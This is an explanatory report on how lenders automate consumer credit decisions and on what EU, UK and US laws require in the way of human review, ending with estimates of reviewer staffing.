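# Human review of automated credit decisions: what lenders can staff and what rules can require

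## How a credit application is decided and where a person can step in

In consumer credit underwriting, a lender decides whether to lend to a person, how much, and at what interest rate. For most of the twentieth century, a bank employee made that decision from a paper file and an interview. Software now makes most of these decisions for personal loans, credit cards and other mass-market products, often within seconds. An automated decision is an approval, refusal, price or block that software produces without a person who is both able and expected to change it first. In human review, a person with the authority to change the outcome examines an individual case. Lenders call these reviewers underwriters, credit analysts or fraud analysts.

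A growing number of laws entitle applicants to human review of at least some decisions. How much this helps applicants depends partly on the wording of the law and partly on practical matters, such as how many cases a lender's staff can review in a day and whether they notice what the software missed. These limits are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the software reaches a decision and when a person can still change it.

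### From application form to decision

Suppose a woman applies for a €5,000 loan on a lender's website. She submits a form listing her income, rent, employment and existing debts. Lenders arrange the next steps in different orders and buy some of them from outside firms, but most follow roughly this sequence.

The lender has to establish that the applicant exists, is who she claims to be, and has the income she states. Software compares her identity document, address and bank details with outside records and with traces of earlier frauds. Upstart, an American company that arranges loans for banks, credit unions and institutional investors, lists income and identity verification among the uses of its models in its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q/A* (2026). The models also check for loan stacking, in which a borrower takes out several loans at once before any lender can see the others. A suspicious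 application triggers a fraud alert, which leads to either a block or a check by a person.

Next the lender requests data from a credit bureau, a firm that collects payment records from many lenders and other businesses and sells them. In Germany this is usually Schufa. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes how German banks combine the bureau's score with an internal rating. The bureau's score reflects factors such as payment defaults and the number of credit cards and current loans. The bank computes the internal rating from the applicant's income, spending and account history.

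A credit score is a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. To build one, analysts take a large set of old loans with known outcomes and estimate how strongly each characteristic, such as a missed payment in the last year or time in the current job, was associated with default. The result is often a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer. The software adds up the points, and the total corresponds to an estimated probability of default. Suppose an applicant's total corresponds to 15%. This means that about 15 of every 100 past borrowers with similar data defaulted and the rest repaid. The lender cannot tell from the score which group she belongs to.

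In addition to the score, the lender uses policy rules, which are fixed conditions that apply whatever the score, such as a minimum age, no open insolvency, and a cap on debt payments as a share of income. Some of these rules are based on legal duties, and others on how much risk the lender's managers will accept.

The cut-off is the score at which approval turns into refusal. A lender can derive it from the money at stake. If a loan that the borrower repays earns the lender a margin G, and a default costs the lender L, then lending to someone with default probability p pays on average as long as

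(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

With G = €600 and L = €4,400, the limit is 600 / 5,000, or 12%. The applicant's 15% risk of default is above this limit. Of every 100 applicants like her, 85 would have repaid, and the lender knows when it sets the cut-off that it will exclude them too.

A refusal can be "wrong" in two ways. The lender may have used false or incomplete data, which a reviewer can often discover by checking the file and making phone calls. Or the data may be correct, but the applicant would have been one of the 85 who repaid. A reviewer cannot know that at the time of the decision, although an experienced one may feel able to guess.

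After the software calculates the score and applies the rules and the cut-off, it approves the application, declines it, or refers it to a reviewer without deciding it. Lenders commonly refer cases close to the cut-off, though there are other ways to select them.

Both rule-based systems and machine-learning models can do this work. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions, such as declining an application if income minus fixed expenses falls below a certain amount. In machine learning, an algorithm learns from past loans how the data relate to default, and it may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody wrote down. In practice the two can overlap, since a bank that uses only hand-written rules may include one that refers to a bureau score statisticians estimated from data. The distinction still matters to a reviewer, who can read a rule and see that it does not fit the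 case but usually gets, at best, an approximate account of which variables counted in a complex machine-learning model.

### Where a person can act

A lender can place a person at four points in this sequence: before every decision, on referral, on request after a decision, and in sample review. The choice determines which applicants' files a reviewer sees.

If a person acts before every decision, the software only recommends a result, and a reviewer confirms or changes it. Züger and colleagues report that the European Commission calls this arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and does not recommend it as a way of providing human oversight. The reviewer is meant to look at every application, but after a long run of mostly sensible recommendations may start approving them without examining the cases ("rubber-stamping").

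Under referral, a person reviews only the cases that the software does not decide. The reviewer has no firm recommendation to follow and has to form a judgement. But the reviewer never sees clear approvals or clear declines, and a decline can look clear because a fact is missing from the form.

That gap is the main reason for review on request, which happens only when the applicant asks after the decision. The applicant can then supply whatever the form left out. This works only for people who know they may ask and who still want the loan when the answer comes.

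In sample review, staff re-examine a random or targeted selection of decided cases to measure errors, which rarely helps an individual applicant directly. The findings inform system-level oversight, in which people supervise the model and its overall results and can change a rule for everyone who applies later. A lender can use several of these arrangements at once. Referral works well with some form of review on request, because a request can prompt review of mistakes the model made with high confidence and therefore did not refer.

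### The traffic light in German banks

Züger and colleagues describe in detail how people and software divide the work inside lenders. They looked at German consumer loans of up to about €1 million, above which banks involve more people. After desk research, they held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer advocacy and non-governmental organisations, then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others came from organisations such as debt-counselling services, Schufa and BaFin, the German financial supervisor.

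In the process that emerged, the bank's software turns the internal rating and the bureau score into a coloured recommendation. Green means that front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should generally reject it. Yellow, which is a referral in the sense above, means that the software has reached no clear result. The loan officer then passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently of the recommendation.

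According to the interviewees, these systems apply rules that follow management's instructions and do not use machine learning. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a plain-language account from the Berlin research institute that led the study, likewise describes if-then rules as the predominant method of assessing creditworthiness. Some employees who used the software every day called it AI, and managers had to explain to the researchers that it was not. Staff who overestimate a set of fixed rules in this way have less reason to question its results.

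It is not obvious whether a green or red light amounts to an automated decision. One credit-risk expert insisted to the researchers that people make the decisions, and that an analyst may approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating. A decision that departs from the software's output is called an override. HIIG describes narrower authority for front-desk staff, who have no power to decide where the data are clear and make decisions only in exceptional cases. On that description, a red light is an automated decision for most applicants even with an employee at the screen, because nobody expects the employee to change it.

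Interviewees in the study described cases that did not fit the automated process. One adviser recalled a couple in which the man had accepted a severance offer shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay easily covered the gap. The rating system had no category for this and treated him as having no income, so the couple would have been refused unless someone overruled it. Another interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He assumed the bank could not grant it until a colleague found the case understandable and told him to process everything by hand. A third pointed out that online forms have no free-text field where applicants can explain an unusual situation.

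Züger and colleagues call this work special case handling and propose it as a distinct role for people in automated processes. It differs from referral, which sends only uncertain cases to an analyst and would not have helped the man with the severance pay, because the software rated him a clear red on the data it had. He got help from an adviser who had heard his story and was free to depart from the standard process. An applicant who fills in the same form alone at home has no such adviser and would have to depend on requesting a review. Züger and colleagues also warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only people who enter and interpret the data.

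The same freedom can work against the customer. An adviser told the researchers that a business client's application looked fine to him until someone in the credit department objected that the bank had once had a default in that sector. A financial researcher said some lenders will refuse even a consumer loan with good figures if the employee has a bad gut feeling, though this happens more with real-estate loans. Züger and colleagues expect staff to be more cautious if their bonus depends on the accuracy of their forecasts than if it depends on the volume of lending. They also expect employees who fear serious consequences for a single mistake to depart from the recommendation less often.

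These interviews show that staff at German lenders can and do work around the software, but not how often. The study does not measure what share of applications turn yellow or whether the loans that staff approved by hand performed well. Many of the people who praised human judgement were describing their own profession. The parental-leave case was also a home loan, where the sum at stake can pay for a good deal of an employee's time. We can't assume that a lender would take the same trouble over €5,000.

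### Lending without a person

Upstart arranges much smaller loans, averaging about $7,600 in the quarter to June 2026. It arranged 558,014 loans that quarter, worth $4.2 billion, and classed 91% as fully automated. In its results of 3 November 2026, Upstart (2026) reported a record 574,089 loans for the quarter to September and again put the automated share at more than 90%. Upstart presents the lack of human involvement as a selling point, whereas the German interviewees described people making the decisions with advice from software.

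Upstart calculates this figure by dividing the number of loans originated from start to finish with no human involvement on its part by the number of all loans originated, excluding its revolving credit line. For personal loans, the process is counted from the first rate request to the payment of the money. For car loans and home-equity credit, it is counted only up to approval, because local requirements and outside parties make some human action necessary before the money can be paid out. Staff involvement in the remaining 9% does not necessarily mean that a person reviewed the credit decision. Upstart employs people to verify borrowers' information, and an employee can check a payslip without reconsidering the decision.

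More importantly, the percentage covers only loans that Upstart made, so it leaves out everyone the software turned down. Upstart (2026) reported 1,497,149 loans for 2025 and a conversion rate of 19.4%, meaning loans as a share of the rate inquiries that it considered legitimate. That implies about 7.7 million inquiries, of which some 6.2 million did not lead to a loan. Many of these people will have received an offer and rejected it, so the approval rate is higher than the conversion rate, and the number of declines is below 6.2 million. Declined applicants are the most likely to want a second look, but Upstart's key metrics include no automation rate for them. Software alone probably issued most of the refusals, since a lender has little commercial reason to pay staff to study applications that will earn it nothing. The published figures can neither confirm nor refute this inference.

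Surveys of the whole financial sector give a more cautious impression, mainly because they count uses of AI rather than credit decisions. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 118 firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. About a quarter of those uses were semi-autonomous, with human oversight intended for critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. A fraud model that screens every card payment and a tool that sorts internal documents each count as one use, and retail banking accounted for 11% of the total. The 2% is therefore not an estimate of the share of credit decisions made without a human. A purely rule-based traffic light of the German kind might not have counted as AI at all.

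The two authorities published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of 196 responding firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but both the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Much of the new material concerns AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy. The 2% figure from 2024 is not comparable, because it referred to uses of AI in general rather than to firms using agents. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as approving customer outcomes, even with planned deployments included.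 This figure does not cover ordinary scorecards, which a lender without such agents could still use to decline thousands of applicants a day.

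## Which decisions the law says a person must review

A lender's software declined a woman's application for €5,000 because her estimated risk of default was 15%, above the lender's limit of 12%. Her right to have a person review the application depends on where she lives. It can also depend on whether she was declined by a fraud check or a credit score, because several laws treat the two differently.

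This section compares the laws on five points: which decisions they cover, whether a person must act before or after the decision, whether review happens by default or only if the applicant asks, what the reviewer must know and have the power to do, and whether the lender may refuse because a review would cost too much. It describes the law as of December 2026, when one right to human review is a few weeks old and another is about to take effect.

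### The EU's general rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted automated decisions in every industry since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

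In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its leading judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 of the GDPR in principle prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Although the article is worded as a right, the prohibition applies whether or not the applicant objects. A lender may automate such a decision only if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include the same three rights.

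The contract exception applies only where automation is "necessary", which can depend partly on the size of a lender's staff. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted the word narrowly, so automation is not necessary if a firm could achieve the same end by a less intrusive method. But they also gave the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may be unable to sift them without software. A lender with thousands of applications a day could make the same argument. Even if that volume justifies an automated decision, the lender must still offer review by a person afterwards.

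The GDPR has no general exception for the cost of human review. Under Article 12, the lender must act on an applicant's request for review free of charge and tell the applicant within one month what it has done. It may take up to two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, and it may refuse or charge a fee only if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A lender with too few reviewers may therefore take longer to answer, within these limits, but it may not refuse a request because it is short of staff.

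Article 22 does not define human intervention. According to the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant supplies. The authorities apply a similar standard to people who act before the decision. If an employee routinely applies the software's result, the human involvement is only token, and the decision is still "solely" automated.

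This standard works fairly well for the German traffic-light system. Article 22 applies to a red light that a front-desk employee cannot override, but not to a yellow application that an analyst judges independently. The standard is harder to apply when the employee has the formal power to override a red light but almost never uses it. Article 22 does not specify how often a person must disagree with the software before her involvement counts, and a low override rate does not prove that she merely defers to it, because the software may be right most of the time.

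### When the score is already the decision

Credit bureaus do not lend money, so for years they could argue that Article 22 applied to their customers and not to them. That argument led to *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after the credit bureau Schufa supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

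The CJEU held that a credit bureau makes a decision under Article 22 when it calculates a person's score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score so that it plays a determining role. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. Schufa's software produced the score automatically, so the remaining question was whether the score affected the applicant significantly. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

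The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain how it calculated the score. The bank would have to explain, but generally could not, because it does not know how the bureau calculated it.

The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". A bank that combines the Schufa score with an internal rating, as Züger and colleagues found German banks do, can argue that neither number determines the result alone. The bank's own records would be a fair test of that argument. If they show that staff hardly ever lend to anyone below a certain bureau score, the internal rating adds little for those applicants.

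The judgment in effect splits human review between two firms. An employee of the credit bureau can correct a false entry and recalculate the score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its staff may have no way to find out why the score is low. An applicant who wants both the score and the refusal reconsidered may have to write to both firms.

The bureau also needs an exception to the prohibition, but it has no loan contract with the applicant. German law permitted the use of scores under certain conditions, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law provided that exception, because it regulated how firms use scores, not how bureaus produce them.

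The judgment does not directly settle whether Article 22 applies when a lender's own software calculates the score and an employee signs off the result, because part of its reasoning depended on three parties being involved. But an employee who nearly always follows the score raises much the same concern whoever calculated it, so a lender that relies on a signature to keep its decisions out of Article 22 is taking a legal risk.

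### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The changes have not passed. The Commission wanted to replace the wording about a right with a statement that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. Member states' governments resisted this in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed a Council draft that appeared to have dropped the Commission's wording. In April, an explanatory note to the next draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exceptions.

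The drafts did keep a clarification of "necessary". Under a recital in the Council of the EU's text of 21 May, a firm would not be barred from automating a decision under the contract exception just because a person could also take it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive one. A lender would no longer need to show that its staff could not cope with the number of applications. The change would make the first decision easier to automate without reducing the duty to review it, because the applicant would keep her right to human intervention afterwards.

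The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the Council and Parliament adopt a common text, lenders have to follow the current Article 22.

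### The new right for borrowers

EU law also has a right to human review specifically for loans, in Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023). The directive replaced the 2008 consumer credit rules and has applied since 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", the consumer may request and obtain human intervention from the lender. She can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her point of view, and obtain a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

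The word "involves" covers far more decisions than "based solely on". Even if a risk analyst spends an hour on an application that was automatically rated yellow before refusing it, the applicant can ask for a review, because the analyst used the rating. Under the GDPR, a bank can avoid the duty to review by showing that its employees actually make the decisions, but this no longer works for consumer loans.

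When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer without delay and disclose any automated assessment. It must also explain the consumer's right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

The 2008 rules excluded loans of less than €200 and credit without interest or other charges. The new directive covers both, and therefore most "buy now, pay later" offers, in which a finance company pays the shop and the customer repays in a few instalments. It generally still excludes shops that finance deferred payment themselves, if they charge no interest and the customer pays within 50 days, or 14 days for large online sellers. The directive also covers most larger loans, up to €100,000. A €60 loan for a pair of shoes, repaid in three instalments, therefore carries the same right to a review as a €60,000 loan, although the lender earns very little on the smaller one.

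EU law does not allow lenders to refuse a review because of its cost. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not specify the training or seniority the reviewer needs. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy. If a reviewer approves a loan too readily, the lender bears the loss, because it cannot cancel an existing contract to the borrower's detriment over an incorrect assessment unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

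These limits affect the two kinds of wrong refusal differently. The man whose severance pay covered the months before his pension could show the reviewer his agreement and bank statement, and the reviewer would have good reason to change the assessment. The woman with the 15% risk has no missing information to give the reviewer. Her lender set the 12% limit for commercial reasons, and a reviewer might well find that someone with an 85% chance of repaying is "likely" to meet her obligations. But the directive gives her no right to the loan, and the lender can reconsider her case properly and refuse again.

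Article 18(3) keeps sensitive data, such as information about health, out of the assessment. But the same article gives the applicant the right to express her point of view, and illness is a common-sense explanation for a run of missed payments. Article 18 contains no instruction for a reviewer who hears about a hospital stay that is relevant to the missed payments but that the assessment may not include.

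A directive takes effect through national law, and member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the laws this one requires. If a country has not done so, a consumer there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private lender. Its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law allows. In such a country, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the more dependable basis for requesting a review, because the GDPR is a regulation and applies without national legislation.

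### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on firms that build or use high-risk AI systems, but it does not entitle a declined applicant to a review. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, except in systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 14 requires the builder of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

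A lender can meet these duties without having anyone read each application. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database, where it generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no comparable rule for lending. The oversight measures have to suit the risks, the system's degree of autonomy and the context in which a lender uses it. How many people that takes is open to argument, but a lender needs at least one. Article 86 entitles an applicant to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that adversely affects her.

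These requirements also apply only if the lender's system counts as AI under the Act. The definition is not meant to include systems that follow only rules written by people. If the German traffic lights are sets of if-then rules, as the interviewees told Züger and colleagues, the banks' own software may fall outside the Act, while the statistical score they buy from a bureau may fall inside it. The GDPR and the consumer credit directive don't make this distinction, because both refer to automated processing of any kind.

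The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to creditworthiness systems from 2 December 2027, a date already in the draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Members of the European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports final adoption on 29 June.

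### The United Kingdom after Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The prohibition no longer applies to decisions that use no sensitive data, so a lender no longer needs a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent to automate a refusal and can rely on its legitimate interests instead. Tighter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

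After the decision, the lender must still give the applicant information about it and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Parliament made no exception for cost. For a declined borrower, the law therefore differs little in practice from the EU's general rule, but she has no equivalent of the broader right in the EU's consumer credit directive, which the UK did not adopt.

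These safeguards apply only to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase now in the statute. Article 22A requires firms to consider, among other things, how far a decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Credit scoring is a clear example. An employee who confirms a decision based almost entirely on a score is therefore unlikely to count as meaningfully involved. The CJEU reasoned similarly in *OQ v Land Hessen*, but that judgment came after Brexit and does not bind UK courts.

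The details of the test for meaningful human involvement are still in draft. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, put its revised guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), out for consultation on 31 March. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In its older guidance on AI, the ICO expected reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation actively, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement for particular types of decision.

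### Reasons instead of review in US federal law

U.S. federal law entitles a declined applicant to reasons but not to review by a person. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell her she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

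The official commentary on Regulation B accepts automated credit decisions. If an "automatic denial" factor, such as a bankruptcy, caused a refusal, the lender must name it. The commentary also describes applications that fall into a grey band between approval and refusal and go to an employee for judgement, much like the German yellow light. If the employee refuses the loan, the stated reasons must come from both the score and the employee's assessment. If the score alone led to the refusal, they must come from the factors in the score. These provisions do not require a lender to have a grey band. Federal law imposes no duty of human review, so Upstart did not need an exemption from one for its largely automated lending.

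If an applicant's credit file contains a false entry, her right to dispute it may achieve much of what a review would, because she can have the bureau correct the entry and then apply again. This right does not help the man with the severance pay, whose data were accurate.

### Colorado's right and its price limit

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will apply to decisions about the state's residents made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas that include employment, housing and any "financial or lending service". It covers outputs that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant. The act applies even if an employee makes the final decision. Its definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes a score, recommendation or classification to guide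 a decision, so ordinary scorecards and hand-written rules can fall under it as well as machine learning.

An applicant can use the right after an adverse outcome. This includes a refusal, and also prices or terms materially worse than similar consumers receive if the difference is likely to materially limit her access to the service. Within 30 days of the decision, the lender must describe the technology's role and explain her rights. It can do this in the notice that federal credit law already requires, if the notice also includes the information Colorado requires. She can then request instructions for correcting false data and an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The right to correction does not cover predictions or scores, so she can ask the lender to correct an income figure but not the score calculated from it.

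The act defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The lender must designate an individual "who has authority to approve, modify, or override a consequential decision". This person "considers relevant, available primary evidence", "is trained to conduct the review" and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of input data and principal factors. The lender need not reveal source code or other trade secrets for this purpose.

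The requirement to review "primary evidence" is likely to take the most working time. Primary evidence presumably means the payslips, bank statements or letter from an employer, whereas a screen with the score, four reason codes and a summary of the application shows only the system's account of the case. The requirement not to default to the output is harder to check from outside, because a reviewer who examined everything and agreed with the software leaves the same result as one who just clicked "confirm".

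These requirements apply only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act, which the new one replaces, required human review on appeal where technically feasible. A lender would have found it hard to argue that review was not feasible, since a person can always read a file. Under the new standard, a lender can also cite the cost of review. The Colorado General Assembly did not define "commercially reasonable", so it is unclear whether a lender may refuse all reviews of small loans, limit reviews to applicants who supply new evidence, or merely take longer when it is busy.

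The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the right to human review by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The process must include public notice, written comments and at least one public hearing. The attorney general may also clarify "materially influence" by setting presumptions and giving examples.

Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, since the act gives applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, a lender will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the state takes action, unless the lender broke the law knowingly or repeatedly or the attorney general considers a fix impossible. Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little added staff for a law that covers lending, employment, housing, insurance and several other fields, the department seems unlikely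 to check routinely how carefully reviewers work.

Federal policy adds some uncertainty. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides (preempts) state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC has proposed a policy statement in response. Colorado's review right seems to fall outside that category, because it requires a lender to reconsider its decision but not to change the model's output. A policy statement also cannot repeal a state law, so a lender that relied on one to ignore Colorado's law would still have to persuade a court that federal law overrides it.

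### California's detailed rules and their narrow reach

California's privacy regulator has written rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including on loans. The rules took effect in 2026, and firms that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets that standard, the consumer can generally opt out of the automated decision beforehand, unless the firm offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn it.

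Few borrowers will benefit from the rules because they are based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which does not apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That information includes what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan, even if the lender turns them down. A separate exemption covers much of the use of credit reports. An applicant might therefore have a right to a human appeal if a bank's software rejects her for a job, but not if it rejects her for a loan. Colorado's act has no general exemption of this kind for lenders.

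### Refusals that come from a fraud check

Several of the laws give an applicant less right to human review when software blocks her application for suspected fraud than when it refuses her a loan because of a risk score. Suppose the woman with the 15% risk had a low risk instead, but a fraud model flagged her as a possible impostor and the software blocked her application. A reviewer could probably do more for her in this case, since a phone call or a second document might prove who she is.

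The right to human review in the EU's consumer credit directive applies to creditworthiness assessments, and a lender can argue that an identity check is not one. The AI Act excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. Colorado's act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, including identity verification, from the decisions that trigger a review. That list ends with "controls required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether those words limit the whole exclusion or only its last items. Colorado's act also excuses a lender from giving explanations that would compromise a legally required fraud-prevention programme. Such secrecy makes sense because an accurate account of what triggered an alert would help other impostors.

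Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's new articles have no general exception for fraud. If software alone blocks an application and the effect is significant, the applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. A national law in the EU may authorise automated fraud checks, but it must preserve that right. Separate rules, with their own deadlines, apply to payments that a bank stops on suspicion of fraud.

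Fraud is not always easy to separate from credit risk. Upstart's models, for example, look for loan stacking, in which a person takes out several loans at once. That person may be committing fraud or may just be desperate for money, and either way the lender has reason to doubt that she will repay. A declined applicant in Colorado may have a right to a review if the lender feeds this signal into a credit score, but may have no such right if the lender calls the model a fraud control.

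The table sets out the answers to the five questions for an applicant whom a lender has declined.

| Law and status | Decisions covered | When a person acts | Automatic or on request | What the reviewer must be able to do | Is cost an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22. Applies since 2018; changes pending | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including a bureau score on which the lender draws strongly | After the decision if an exception applies; otherwise before it | On request | Assess all relevant data and change the decision, according to the authorities' guidelines | No, though many requests can justify a later answer |
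| EU: Directive 2023/2225, Article 18(8). Applies since 20 November 2026 through national law | Any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | After the decision | On request | Explain the assessment, hear the applicant, review assessment and decision | No |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26. Apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | AI systems for creditworthiness and credit scores, except fraud detection | While the system is in use, not necessarily in each case | The lender must organise oversight; no individual right to review | Understand the system, resist automation bias, reverse outputs, stop the system | No, but measures must be proportionate |
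| UK: Articles 22A to 22D. In force since 5 February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | After the decision | On request | Intervene on behalf of the lender; ICO guidance issued in draft | No |
| US federal credit law. In force | Refusals and other adverse credit decisions | No duty of review | Reasons only | No requirement | Does not arise |
| Colorado: SB 26-189. Applies from 1 January 2027 | Adverse outcomes that an automated output materially influenced, except fraud prevention | After the decision | On request | Consider primary evidence, understand the output, override it; needs training | Yes, beyond what is "commercially reasonable" |
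| California: privacy rules. Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions without human involvement; most consumer-loan data exempt | Before the decision after an opt-out, or after it on appeal | On request | Interpret the output, analyse other information, change the decision | No general exception |

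## How many reviewers a lender would need

Of the laws that give a declined borrower a review, only Colorado's lets the lender plead the expense. Under the others, a lender has to employ enough people to answer the requests it receives. It can estimate how many with one line of arithmetic:

reviewers = cases × share reviewed × handling time ÷ (hours on duty × utilisation)

The part before the division sign is the amount of review work in a year. Handling time is the time a reviewer spends working on one case. It includes reading the file, phoning the applicant and writing down the reasons, but not days spent waiting for a payslip. The part in brackets is the time one employee can spend on cases. Hours on duty exclude holidays, illness, training and meetings. Utilisation is the share of hours on duty spent on cases.

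### One lender, worked through

As an illustration, suppose a lender receives 1,000,000 applications a year and declines 600,000. Suppose also that each reviewer is on duty for 1,500 hours a year, spends 85% of that time on cases and needs 15 minutes per case. An employee with a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year, so 1,500 hours on duty allows for a fairly normal amount of leave, sickness and training.

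Such a reviewer has 1,275 hours a year for cases (1,500 × 85%) and, at four cases an hour, can review 5,100 a year. The lender would need about 196 reviewers to look at every application, 118 to look at every decline, or 2.4 to review cases only on request if 2% of declined applicants asked. The table repeats the calculation for a 3-minute review, which is enough time to read a summary screen, and a 60-minute review, which is enough to go through bank statements and talk to the applicant. The last row assumes that a reviewer costs the lender $90,000 a year (also illustrative).

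| Cases reviewed | Cases a year | Reviewers at 3 minutes | Reviewers at 15 minutes | Reviewers at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 1,000,000 | 39 | 196 | 784 |
| Every decline | 600,000 | 24 | 118 | 471 |
| On request, if 2% of declined applicants ask | 12,000 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Cost of one review | | $3.53 | $17.65 | $70.59 |

The number of reviewers a lender needs depends more on which cases are reviewed than on how long each review takes. Lengthening each review from 3 minutes to 60 multiplies the staff by 20, while reviewing every application instead of only those where the applicant requests it multiplies the staff by about 83. A lender that reviews only on request can therefore spend an hour on each review and still employ fewer people than one that spends 3 minutes on every application.

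### What mortgage files suggest about handling time

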